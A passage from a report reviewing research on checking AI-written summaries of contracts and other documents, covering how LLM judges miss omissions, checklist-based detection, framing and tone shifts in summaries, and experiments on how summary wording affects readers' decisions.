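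Tan and colleagues also found that splitting legal sentences too finely changes their meaning. In one case, the Court of Appeal disagreed with the High Court's conclusion that some online listings weren't aimed at UK consumers. Splitting a sentence about this ruling into single clauses produces the claim that the listings weren't aimed at UK consumers, which the Court of Appeal rejected. The researchers therefore used longer points. Their test is small, its models date from 2024, and it compares summaries with another summary rather than with the source.

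Model judges also have trouble with partial matches, such as "liability is capped" and "liability is capped except under section 14.3". These matter a great deal in contracts. In the *Gavel* benchmark, the judge decides whether two versions of a fact are equal, one contains the other, or they differ. Dou and colleagues compared five models' decisions with human ones on single-value items. Gemma 3 27B did best, agreeing with humans 74% of the time, while GPT-5 agreed 57% of the time.

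### Judges that argue before an adjudicator

Having models argue both sides can make an AI judge more useful. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used three copies of Llama 3.1 70B to help people check summaries for faithfulness. An Advocate gave evidence that the source supported a summary sentence, and a Skeptic gave evidence that it didn't. Both had to cite numbered sentences in the source. An Adjudicator then checked their arguments against the source and proposed a label, and a human annotator made the final decision.

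Two experts later relabelled 624 sentences from this dataset and 624 from an earlier one, whose annotators had seen a single AI verdict. The debate-assisted labels were 92.8% accurate and the earlier ones 80.1%, giving equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences. In the earlier dataset, 95% of the wrong labels agreed with the AI's verdict, so the annotators had mostly accepted its mistakes.

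The two datasets contain different texts and summaries, so the debate may not explain the whole difference. The debate also assisted human judges, and none of the texts were legal. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's contract test, debate without people helped little with omissions, because debate can only assess statements that have already been written.

Min and colleagues also tested ordinary LLM judges. On English texts, faithfulness scores from four models from 2024 correlated with human scores at 0.55 to 0.67. Their completeness scores correlated more strongly, at 0.65 to 0.74, but completeness here meant coverage of a prepared list of key facts, which is probably much easier to judge than whether anything is missing.

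### Why judges overlook what is missing

In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues tested that harder question on medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. The lead author works for Composo, which sells such checks, and the test included the company's own judge.

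The researchers first built notes that included every fact on a list taken from the transcript. They then made 293 copies with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Eight versions of a judge, all built on the same GPT model, scored the flawed notes and the clean ones. A judge that always gives the flawed note the lower score gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

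These scores come from comparing two versions of a note, but in practice a judge sees only one. Given a single note, the best of the eight that kept false alarms below 10% flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. Some yes/no versions of the judge caught over 40% of the omissions but also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

Composo's own judge had a line in its prompt saying that "omissions are NOT errors". The researchers tried three wordings:

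| Prompt wording | Notes with an omission that the judge flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped, with that line | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| With the line deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| With an instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line had no effect. A direct instruction helped somewhat, but the judge still missed three out of four omissions. Asking the judge eight times and combining the answers didn't produce a usable detector, and neither did letting software rewrite the prompt within the same limits. A Gemini judge had the same weakness, though one version caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, so the choice of model makes some difference.

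Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves nothing in the note for the judge to point to. Earlier research they cite traces the problem to attention, which has no text to focus on where there is a gap. A judge checking the software agreement's three-sentence summary for omissions would have the same problem.

### What restored detection

The remedy was to ask a judge about specific facts instead of asking what was missing. A model first listed the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then decided whether the note included each one. On a held-out set of notes, this form of the completeness check scored 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best ordinary judge.

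When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. They estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the total improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. More time to reason also helped some ordinary judges, but none reached 0.79.

Averaging can also hide an omission that the check correctly found. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, since each flawed note lacked only one fact out of about 38. The researchers got better results by flagging any note that lacked a critical fact. A contract summary checked against 20 terms could likewise score 95% while omitting the one on renewal.

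Two methods worked well enough to consider using. The first used separate steps, including a grade for how critical each fact was. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones, at $0.45 a note. The second put the whole procedure into one long prompt with plenty of room to reason. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones, for about $0.05 a note, but it gave only a score, while the first named the missing fact. Even the second method missed 63% of the notes with an omission, so the lack of a flag is far from proof that a note is complete.

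In 57 notes, the fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere. The step-by-step method flagged none of these notes, and the long prompt flagged only four. A contract summary could have the same problem if its price table mentioned a fourth year but its renewal section left it out. False alarms also rose to 22% and 44% on real notes from commercial products, because these were less complete than the notes the researchers had repaired. Anyone who adopts such a detector has to reset its threshold on their own documents.

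The step-by-step method was worse than an ordinary judge at detecting added or altered content. Its coverage score was 0.66 on those errors, compared with 0.94 for the best ordinary judge, because an invented fact doesn't reduce coverage. The single long prompt handled both kinds of error, but a system that relies on a coverage score needs a separate faithfulness check.

### Where the list can come from

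*OmitEHR* gets its list from a small model. Stanford researchers trained the model on 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a summary written by a clinician, to predict which sentences in the records a clinician would include. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to be included, and an LLM checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Any sentence the summary doesn't cover is treated as a suspected omission.

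In the review of 25 hospital summaries, all written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two clinicians judged ten suspected omissions per summary from *OmitEHR* and ten from a rival method, in which an LLM rated the importance of every sentence. They didn't know which method had flagged each omission. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten from *OmitEHR* and 3.3 of the ten from the rival. Both clinicians confirmed 2.8 from *OmitEHR* and 0.7 from the rival. The trained model in *OmitEHR* also cost about a sixth as much, at $0.03 to $0.13 a summary.

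These figures measure how many of the suspected omissions were real, but they don't count omissions that both methods missed. Each suspected omission came with an AI-written explanation of its background, which may have influenced the clinicians. The researchers included no plainly unimportant items, so there is no way to tell how readily the clinicians would have confirmed anything they were shown.

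Both of these studies are medical. A company with thousands of old contracts and good summaries of them could try the same approach, but few buyers have such an archive. A model trained this way would also learn the gaps in the old summaries, so if the purchasing department never mentioned renewals, the list would omit them too.

The closest legal equivalent is GAVEL-Agent, which Dou and colleagues built to fill in their 26-item checklist directly from court records. The agent is a language model with three tools for listing the documents, reading up to 10,000 tokens at a time and searching for text patterns, and three more for looking up, adding and correcting checklist entries. Every entry must quote the text that supports it and give the document and location, so a person or a simple program can check that the quotation appears there.

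The best version used 26 agents, one for each item, running on the small open model Qwen3 30B-A3B. It scored 43.5 out of 100, close to the 46.9 that GPT-4.1 got by reading the whole record, and processed 36% fewer tokens. A single agent looking for all 26 items did worse. GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it only had to extract the items from an expert's summary, so finding the facts in the source is evidently much harder than finding them in a short text.

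GAVEL-Agent was more precise than the methods that read everything, but it found less. That makes it poorly suited to checking completeness, because if the agent never finds an item in the contract, nobody will learn from the check that the summary omits it. The agent's strategy also depended on the model. GPT-oss 20B mostly searched for words, so in a contract it could miss a renewal clause that says the agreement "continues for a further period" and never uses the word "renew". There is little reason to accept that risk when a model can read the whole contract.

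Neither GAVEL-Agent nor the test by Tan and colleagues measures how often a judge detects that a term has been deliberately removed from a contract summary. A legal team could run a small version of the medical experiment to find out. The team would start with 20 summaries that a lawyer has confirmed are complete, delete one term from a copy of each, and check which copies the judge flags. It would also need to test the unaltered summaries, because a judge that flags every summary would otherwise appear to catch every omission.

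### Citations, a second model or a lawyer

A buyer who can't do both checks alone can get three main kinds of help. The first two costs below are rough estimates, and the lawyer's fee is assumed for the example.

| Help | Cost | What it can catch | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from each statement to its clause | Very little to produce, plus about half an hour to read the clauses behind 16 statements | Invented terms, wrong figures, dropped conditions in the linked clause | Omitted terms, and other clauses that override the linked one |
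| A second model | From $0.03 to $0.45 a document in the medical studies, probably more for a long contract | Many unsupported statements, and omissions if it works from a list | Terms not on its list, and mistakes that both models make |
| A lawyer | $600 for two hours at $300 an hour | Unusual terms, and clauses that change each other's effect | Anything in documents the lawyer didn't receive, and whatever the lawyer overlooks |

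A link lets readers judge the evidence themselves, while a second model usually gives them a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of help at Google DeepMind. The task was to use the web to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

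The AI checker answered each question 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when the people also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its opinion. When they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as people got more practice, and help that included a verdict became harmful.

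Unlike evidence on the web, the evidence in a contract is all in one document, but it is harder to understand. Still, the result supports showing the buyer the price clause beside "$120,000 a year", without the green tick. It also suggests having a person review any statements on which repeated runs of the model disagree. That won't catch omissions, because if every run leaves out a term, the runs don't disagree about it.

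A second model should preferably come from a different company. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. *Generative Gap Filling* suggests that a different model may still share the first one's blind spots. The second model will also probably miss omissions, as the medical judges did, unless someone gives it a list of what the summary should include or tells it to write one from the contract before it sees the summary.

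Lawyers also miss things when they check contract summaries, though this report has no good figure for how often. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they noticed omissions about as often as wrong statements. A lawyer who starts from the AI summary may also check only what it mentions, so the buyer should ask for the list of material terms before the lawyer reads the summary.

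A $600 review of the software agreement costs about 0.4% of the $147,005 that an unwanted fourth year would cost, so it is worth paying for if it has better than about a 1 in 245 chance of preventing that year. For a $30 app subscription, nobody would pay for more than links and a second model.

The buyer could also do the completeness check first and pay for half an hour of the lawyer's time on section 14.3 and the missing items. This saves $450, but the lawyer then sees only the problems the buyer has already found.

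## How wording and emphasis shift what readers accept

A summary can pass both checks and still push the buyer towards one answer. Two true descriptions of the same 7% price rise can leave different impressions, and comparing either description with the contract won't reveal a problem.

Researchers can measure how often AI summaries change the tone or emphasis of a text without involving readers, but they have to observe people making decisions to find out whether those changes affect what people accept. They need both kinds of evidence because frequent changes might not affect whether anyone signs, while rare ones could seriously harm a few buyers.

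### How often AI summaries change the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured changes of tone by having four models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the original's. A change from neutral to negative counts the same as a change from negative to positive.

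The average was 21.86%. The UC San Diego team added two newer models after a peer reviewer asked about them. The average in the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), is 26.42%. The table combines the original results with the added models' figures from the team's replies to reviewers.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Summary favours the opening, reviews | Summary favours the opening, interviews |
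|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (added) | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (added) | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

Adding two models raised the average tone figure from 21.86% (eight figures from four models) to 26.42% (12 figures from six). That is a reason to doubt that newer models change the tone less. But both added models are open models from 2025 and far less capable than the best ones now on sale, so frontier models may behave differently.

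The last two columns measure emphasis. The researchers cut each source into thirds and used software to compare the meaning of each third with that of the summary. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if it was more similar to the first third than to the middle third by at least 0.05. The threshold was a rule of thumb, and the measure ignores the final third. A contract summary that favoured the opening would give too much space to the parties and the scope of the licence, and too little to liability and termination.

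In the interviews, most changes of tone were between neutral and negative, in both directions. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries from three of the original models and 21.2% of those from Phi-3 Mini. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) is about the opposite problem, a positivity bias in AI summaries of consumer reviews. The direction of the change may well depend on the model and its developer's instructions.

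Some of the measured changes are probably noise, and the lower figures in the table could contain a good deal of it. The team tested GPT-4o-mini by having it predict the star ratings of 500 reviews from their text, and it put 92% of them in the right class. If 8% of the labels were wrong at random, in both originals and summaries, about 15% of the pairs would contain at least one wrong label. That is roughly the rate at which three of the four original models appeared to change the tone of reviews. Real errors should produce fewer false changes than this, because a review that is hard to classify will often get the same wrong label twice. Some of the 8% may also not be labeling errors, since some customers give stars that don't match their words.

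The team's own example shows how debatable a change of framing can be. A customer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpaper but finds 8 GB of storage too small and is returning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the apps, the storage, the battery drain and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the summary counted as changing the framing. But the customer wrote "I am disappointed" and returned the tablet, so many people would call the summary fair.

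Contracts create a further difficulty because they have little tone. A clause that caps liability benefits one party at the other's expense, but the drafter usually writes it in the same flat language as the rest of the contract. If a labeller classed nearly every contract as neutral, the measure would in effect count how often summaries add a tone. That could be useful, but it wouldn't detect a neutral summary that puts the renewal clause in the last line.

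The team also tried 18 ways of reducing these changes, with little success. In one, they instructed the model to be an unbiased summariser and not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment. With Llama 3 8B, this lowered the rate of tone changes in interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%, but raised it in reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%. It also raised the share of review summaries that favoured the opening from 7.0% to 22.9%.

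The method that worked best for tone in the reviews made the model less likely to choose negative words. It lowered the rate for Llama 3 8B by less than a percentage point, to 13.6%, and raised the share of summaries that favoured the opening to 18.4%. Using it on contracts would be a mistake, because negative words such as "penalty", "breach" and "forfeit" often warn the buyer.

### Comparing models with human summarisers

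One peer reviewer objected that Alessa and colleagues in San Diego had no human summaries for comparison. Every summariser has to choose what to emphasise, so a model that changes the tone in a fifth of cases may be no worse than a person. The team accepted that they couldn't tell from their study whether it was.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) include a human baseline in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They studied 15,499 summaries of BBC News articles. The summaries came from 27 systems, all dating from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama models. They classified a summary as framed if it presented the story from an identifiable point of view, for example by assigning blame or stressing one side.

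In one example, the human summary reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold in South Africa as burgers and sausages. The AI summary reports that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries can fit the facts in the article and could pass an accuracy check, but the AI summary's wording also influences how readers feel about those facts.

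Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. To see how far the votes could be trusted, an expert labelled 320 of the AI summaries and consulted a second expert on uncertain cases. The majority vote and the expert labels had a kappa of 0.62. The expert labels confirmed 77.8% of the summaries that the models had called framed, but also marked as framed 16.3% of those that the models had called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each "framed" vote as 0.778 and each "not framed" vote as 0.163. If p is the share of a system's summaries that the models called framed, its adjusted rate is:

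adjusted rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p) = 0.163 + 0.615p

The adjustment keeps every rate between 16.3% and 77.8%, and shrinks a 10-point difference between two systems to about 6 points. It assumes that the voting models make the same kinds of mistake on every system's summaries. The expert checked only AI summaries, so nobody knows whether the adjustment works for human-written ones.

Subject to that caution, many of the larger models framed the news more often than the BBC's writers did. In political news, the writers' rate was about 53%, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded it. In health and science, the writers' rate was 31%, which many of the larger models also exceeded. Small models often had lower rates than the writers, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that these models' summaries were too poorly written to convey any point of view.

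Models with extra training on the BBC summaries framed less than the same models without it, by 8 to 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This suggests that a company with a good archive of flat, factual contract summaries could train a model to imitate their style. Putting a few of the summaries in the prompt would be cheaper, but the study didn't test that approach.

Framed texts were also longer, averaging 147 words compared with 83 for the rest. The correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19), but the human summaries are single sentences, which leave less room for comment, so length may explain some of the gap between people and the wordier models. The benchmark doesn't measure what readers did after reading the summaries.

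### What shoppers did after reading summaries that were too positive

Another objection to the San Diego paper was that nobody had tested whether the changes affect human decisions, so the team ran an experiment. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, then decided whether they would buy the products.

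The experiment included only cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. People who read the summaries chose the product about 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The "32% more likely" to buy in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points, and the increase relative to 52% is about 62%.

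These results have limited relevance to framing because the summaries were wrong. A positive summary of a negative review misreports the customer's opinion, so it is closer to a distortion than to a choice among true statements. In the software agreement, the nearest equivalent would be calling the liability cap generous when section 14.3 exposed the buyer to unlimited claims. The experiment shows that people act on an AI summary's mistaken tone. It doesn't show how much a true but slanted summary would influence them.

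As the team describes it, the study also had no group that read a faithful AI summary. A summary is shorter and tidier than a rambling review, and that alone might make a product more appealing, so some of the 32 points could come from the format rather than the tone.

The 32-point gap in purchases is unlikely to be an accident, but the evidence for it is weaker than the team's reported chi-squared value of 78 implies. For a table with two groups and two outcomes, that value can't exceed the number of observations, so the 70 people must have made more than one choice each on average. If the two groups of choices were the same size, there were roughly 660 choices in total, or nine or ten per person. An ordinary chi-squared test treats these choices as independent, although one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

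The error the team tested was also rare. In the original results, only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. If those summaries made their readers 32 points more likely to buy and the others had no effect, purchases would rise by about 1.3 points overall. The more common change, from positive to neutral, might well reduce purchases, but the experiment didn't include it.

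Alessa suggested in the university's article that the impact "could be much more extreme" when more is at stake. That is a guess, and people may instead read more carefully when they have more to lose.

AI text can also improve decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in the UK and the US on four scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias. The biases included anchoring, in which an irrelevant first number influences a later judgment, and the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because they have already paid for it. Participants either had no AI help, could click for advice, saw advice automatically, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice could reduce biased choices, but its effect depended on the bias and on how the advice appeared. Participants read advice about a decision,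 not a summary of a document, so the result is only a reminder that an AI's wording can improve readers' judgment as well as distort it.

### How padding and irrelevant detail cause different mistakes

In the San Diego experiment, buying a headlamp was neither a right nor a wrong choice. A better test for contracts would pay people for choosing correctly and include offers that deserve rejection. *Cognitive Economic Curves* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports a paid test with privacy policies.

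The researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific. Each made 36 decisions to accept or reject an imaginary app based on its privacy policy. Before each decision, the participant saw a list of five "red flags", practices to avoid such as using the phone's location. The policy disclosed which of them the app used. An app was good if it used two or fewer and bad otherwise. Half the apps were good on average, so a participant couldn't do well by always accepting.

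Participants began each round with 50 coins, each worth a 1% chance of an $8 bonus. Rejecting the app kept the 50 coins. Accepting a good app added 0, 5 or 50 coins, depending on the round, and accepting a bad one took away the same number. In the highest-stakes rounds, accepting a good app therefore guaranteed the bonus and accepting a bad one ruled it out. The researchers paid out on one random round, so a high-stakes decision was worth about 11 cents on average. They tested everyone on the rules beforehand and made them scroll to the end of each policy before choosing.

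The policies came in four versions:

| | Only the five relevant practices | Ten irrelevant practices added |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | Short sentences, one practice to a line | The same style, with 15 practices |
| Verbose | Long, legalistic sentences, with two or three practices to a paragraph | The same style, with 15 practices |

Counting only correct decisions would hide which kind of mistake readers tend to make. Suppose people who read one version accept 80% of the good apps and 30% of the bad ones, while people who read another accept 60% of the good apps and 10% of the bad ones. Because half the apps are good, both groups are right 75% of the time, but the first group mostly errs by accepting bad apps and the second by rejecting good ones.

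Bucher and colleagues therefore plotted the chance that people accept an app against what accepting it is worth. They call the result a cognitive economic curve. If P(d) is the chance of accepting a good app with stakes of d, and P(−d) is the chance of accepting a bad one, the benefit from reading the policy is:

U(d) = d × [P(d) − P(−d)] / 2

In both made-up groups the difference is 50 points, so with stakes of 50% the benefit is a 12.5 percentage point increase in the chance of winning. A perfect reader would gain 25 points. If people do well only when the stakes are high, the researchers infer that the text took effort to read, and they subtract an estimate of that effort. The result is a clarity score, where 100% means perfect choices at every level of stakes and 0% means choices no better than blind ones.

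Irrelevant practices made people reject more good apps, and verbose wording made them accept more bad ones. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.01), and neither change increased the other type of error. Bucher and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in charts, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

Irrelevant detail reduced overall accuracy more than verbosity did. People made better choices with a verbose policy about five practices than with a succinct one about 15, even though they spent less time on the verbose policy. A clear layout couldn't make up for the extra content. The verbose versions had worse scores on the Flesch formula, a common measure of readability, but adding the ten irrelevant practices hardly changed the score because the formula doesn't account for the length of a text.

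The effects also varied between people. About 62% of participants got a better clarity score with the short, relevant policies than with the long, padded ones. The rest didn't, but each person made so few decisions that chance may explain many of these cases.

The researchers suggest that irrelevant detail makes good features harder to notice, and that verbose wording does the same to bad features. A simpler explanation for the first effect may be that participants mistook some irrelevant items for red flags, counted too many, and rejected good apps. The irrelevant items were also privacy practices, and on average the app did half of them. If so, irrelevant details should put people off mainly when they sound like risks, and a list of pleasant but irrelevant features could have the opposite effect.

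The verbose policies also had a different layout, with several practices combined in one paragraph, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wordy sentences from that of burying one practice among others. The two often occur together in contract clauses.

The results on stakes are relevant to Alessa's guess. Accuracy rose as the stakes increased, mostly between no stakes and low stakes. But higher stakes reduced wrong rejections much more than wrong acceptances, and people with more to lose still accepted bad apps almost as readily. Stakes worth 11 cents on average are weak evidence of how people would treat a $385,788 agreement, but it would be unwise to assume that a buyer's caution will make up for a badly written summary.

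Participants also had an advantage over most buyers because they knew in advance which five things mattered. A buyer with no checklist also has to work out which parts are irrelevant, so padding and irrelevant detail might do more harm, though the experiment can't confirm this.

### Three true summaries of one agreement

In this example, section 14.3 removes the cap on the supplier's liability for data leaks and patent claims, and "Fees" means the subscription charges for the 12 months before a claim. The three summaries below contain the same facts, limited to the term, price, renewal and liability to keep them short.

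| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | The agreement runs for three years from 1 January 2027. The fee is $120,000 in the first year and rises 7% a year, which comes to $385,788 over the term. The agreement renews for a fourth year at $147,005 unless you cancel by the start of October 2029. The supplier's liability has a cap of the last 12 months' subscription charges, which doesn't apply to data leaks or patent claims. |
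| Reassuring | The supplier has unlimited liability for data leaks and patent claims, and for other claims it is liable for up to the last 12 months' subscription charges. The price is predictable. It starts at $120,000 and rises by a fixed 7% a year, for a total of $385,788 over three years from 1 January 2027. You can leave at the end of the term by cancelling by the start of October 2029. Otherwise, your access continues for a fourth year at $147,005. |
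| Warning | You will owe $147,005 for a fourth year unless you cancel by the start of October 2029. Before that, you are committing to pay $385,788 over three years from 1 January 2027, because the $120,000 fee goes up 7% every year. If the supplier causes you a loss, you can't recover more than the last 12 months' subscription charges, however large the loss. The only exceptions are data leaks and patent claims. |

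All three versions would pass a faithfulness check and get the same score on a completeness check. They differ most obviously in how they present the renewal. The reassuring version puts it last and describes it as continued access, while the warning version begins with it and describes it as a debt.

None of the experiments above used contract summaries, so they support predictions about the direction of an effect but not its size.

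| Change to the plain version | Nearest finding | Predicted response | Main weakness of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the reassuring wording | Shoppers chose products more often after reading summaries that were too positive | More acceptances, whether or not the agreement is a good one | Those summaries misreported their source, while this one doesn't |
| Use the warning wording | The same experiment, assuming that the effect also works in reverse | Fewer acceptances | The San Diego team didn't test summaries that were too negative |
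| Add ten true but unimportant terms, such as rules on using the supplier's logo | Irrelevant practices led people to reject good apps | More rejections of a good agreement | The participants had a list of what mattered, and the irrelevant items may have sounded like risks |
| Rewrite it in long, legalistic paragraphs | Verbose policies led people to accept bad apps | More acceptances of a bad agreement | The layout changed along with the wording |

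The results of Bucher and colleagues don't predict any difference between the three versions, which contain the same facts and are similar in length. They apply to the last two rows, where someone lengthens the summary. The prediction about legalistic paragraphs probably matters most for buyers, because the mistake it describes is signing a bad agreement. The same prediction applies to a model that copies the contract's sentences to avoid errors.

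No order is neutral, since something has to come first. Putting the most costly terms at the top guards against mistakes near the end of a long summary, but it also makes the summary more like the warning version. That seems acceptable when the buyer can't easily leave after signing, though it could put the buyer off a good agreement. A company comparing several suppliers can at least fix the order of items in advance, so that each offer is treated the same way. A buyer with only one offer can ask for both a reassuring version and a warning version, and read them before deciding. If the decision depends on which version the buyer read last, the buyer needs to read the contract's clauses.

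### How to test this on contracts

An experiment on contracts could borrow most of its design from existing work. Slides on the FTC's website discuss an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which people saw no summary, a balanced summary or one with only positive content. The summaries could also carry a label that attributed them to a human or to an AI. The discussant recommended estimating the effect of each feature separately, with a model that looks like this (leaving out the participants' characteristics):

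Y = α + τ_S·S + τ_P·P + τ_H·H + τ_A·A + τ_PH·(P × H) + τ_PA·(P × A) + error

Y is the response. S is 1 if the person saw any summary, and P is 1 if that summary was positive-only. H is 1 if the label named a human, and A is 1 if it named an AI. τ_P is the effect of making an unlabeled summary positive-only. With an AI label, the effect is τ_P + τ_PA, so a negative τ_PA would mean that the label makes readers more resistant to the slant.

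A contract version would need two changes. First, the researchers would have to replace the positive-only summary with something like the reassuring version above, which keeps all the facts. A positive-only summary would omit material terms, so it would test omission as well as framing. Second, they should show some participants a good agreement and others a bad one, as Bucher and colleagues did with their apps. If the reassuring wording raised acceptance of both, it would be persuading people without informing them. A summary that helped people understand the deal would raise acceptance of the good agreement and lower acceptance of the bad one.

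If half the readers of the plain version accepted the agreement, the study would need only about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% with the reassuring version, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing three versions of both a good and a bad agreement would need about 2,300 people, or fewer if each person judged several contracts and the analysis accounted for that.

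## What readers understand and check

An experiment of that kind would show whether wording changes what buyers accept, but not whether they decide better with an AI summary than with the contract itself, or than with neither. Testing that requires three groups of readers, one for each condition, and a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. The closest studies leave out at least one of the groups, and several recorded only how people said they felt.

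### Compared with an unread contract

The best argument for AI summaries is that hardly anybody reads the contract. Manor and Li cite research in which up to 98% of users didn't fully read terms of service before accepting them. *Demo* (2025) describes a question-answering tool for such terms. It cites a finding that 86% of users spent less than a minute on them and 93% accepted them despite deliberately unreasonable clauses. Both sets of figures probably come from the same experiment. *Demo* also cites an estimate that reading every policy an American internet user encounters would take 201 hours a year, so skipping them is reasonable.

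In a trial reported in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked parents to decide whether their child could use a learning website. The 46 parents who saw the site's privacy policy as plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it, and only eight of them passed a short quiz on its main points.

A hypothetical example shows how much a summary could improve on this. Suppose 100 small businesses sign the software agreement, and five of them would read far enough to find the renewal clause. If 60 would read a summary, and the tool reports the renewal 80% of the time, 48 would learn about it, nearly ten times as many, even though the tool sometimes leaves it out.

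The other 12 who read a summary are a concern because, if it doesn't mention a renewal, they may think there is nothing to ask. Someone who has read nothing is at least aware of that, and might ask a colleague how the agreement ends. The usual objection to summaries is that they can add confidence faster than understanding. In *AI tools give buyers false confidence while overlooking red flags* (Williams, 2026), the co-founder of BuySecure makes this point about home buyers, though he offers no data and recommends specialised contract-review platforms instead.

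Comparing a summary with an unread contract is fair for a music app's terms, but less so for a larger deal. A company about to commit $385,788 would often have somebody read the agreement, and if a summary replaces that person, the company may end up knowing less.

### Studies that tested understanding

For *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management Through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (2024), Sun, Zhou and Jiang randomly divided 100 people into two groups of 50. One group read a website's privacy policy, while the other used an assistant, built on GPT-4o-mini, that summarised the policy, pointed out important parts and answered questions. Everyone then took a three-question quiz.

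| Average result | Read the policy | Used the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Time | 15.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Trust in the information, out of 5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Confidence in managing their privacy, out of 5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

On these figures, readers did better with the assistant than with the document, and took about a third of the time. But three questions can't cover much of a policy, and two of them offered "All of the above" as an answer, which is a good guess for anyone who knows roughly what privacy policies contain. Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The paper reports an effect size of 2.32 for time, but its means and standard deviations imply about 4.7.

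The control group also spent unusually long on a policy, nearly 16 minutes, whereas the typical parent in Ma and colleagues' plain-text group spent 10 seconds. A control group that spent a more typical amount of time might have scored lower, which would have increased the assistant's advantage, but Sun and colleagues didn't include one.

A much larger study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller benefit. It tested 4,563 people on 31 short texts. Participants saw the original, a version that Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten in simpler language, or both. Only half the groups could look at the text while answering questions.

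When readers could see the text while answering, simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. In the legal part of the study, 806 people without a legal background answered ten questions on five texts about topics such as housing and contracts. Simplification raised their scores by 3.5 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer in every 29 questions. The researchers work for Google, which makes Gemini, but the result isn't favorable enough to suggest bias.

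The rewrites were supposed to keep all the information, so the study tested plain language rather than summarising and provides little evidence about the harm from a summary that leaves terms out. It probably also understates the benefit of a good summary. The team shortened the texts after a pilot because long ones turned the task into a search for the answer, and sparing readers that search is a large part of what a contract summary does.

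Readers' confidence rose in both studies. Guidroz and colleagues warn that confidence is "not a good proxy for comprehension", since people felt more sure of their answers even in subjects where their scores barely improved. But understanding also rose, and the scales are too different to tell which rose more. An objection to summaries based on overconfidence would need evidence about how sure people are when they are wrong.

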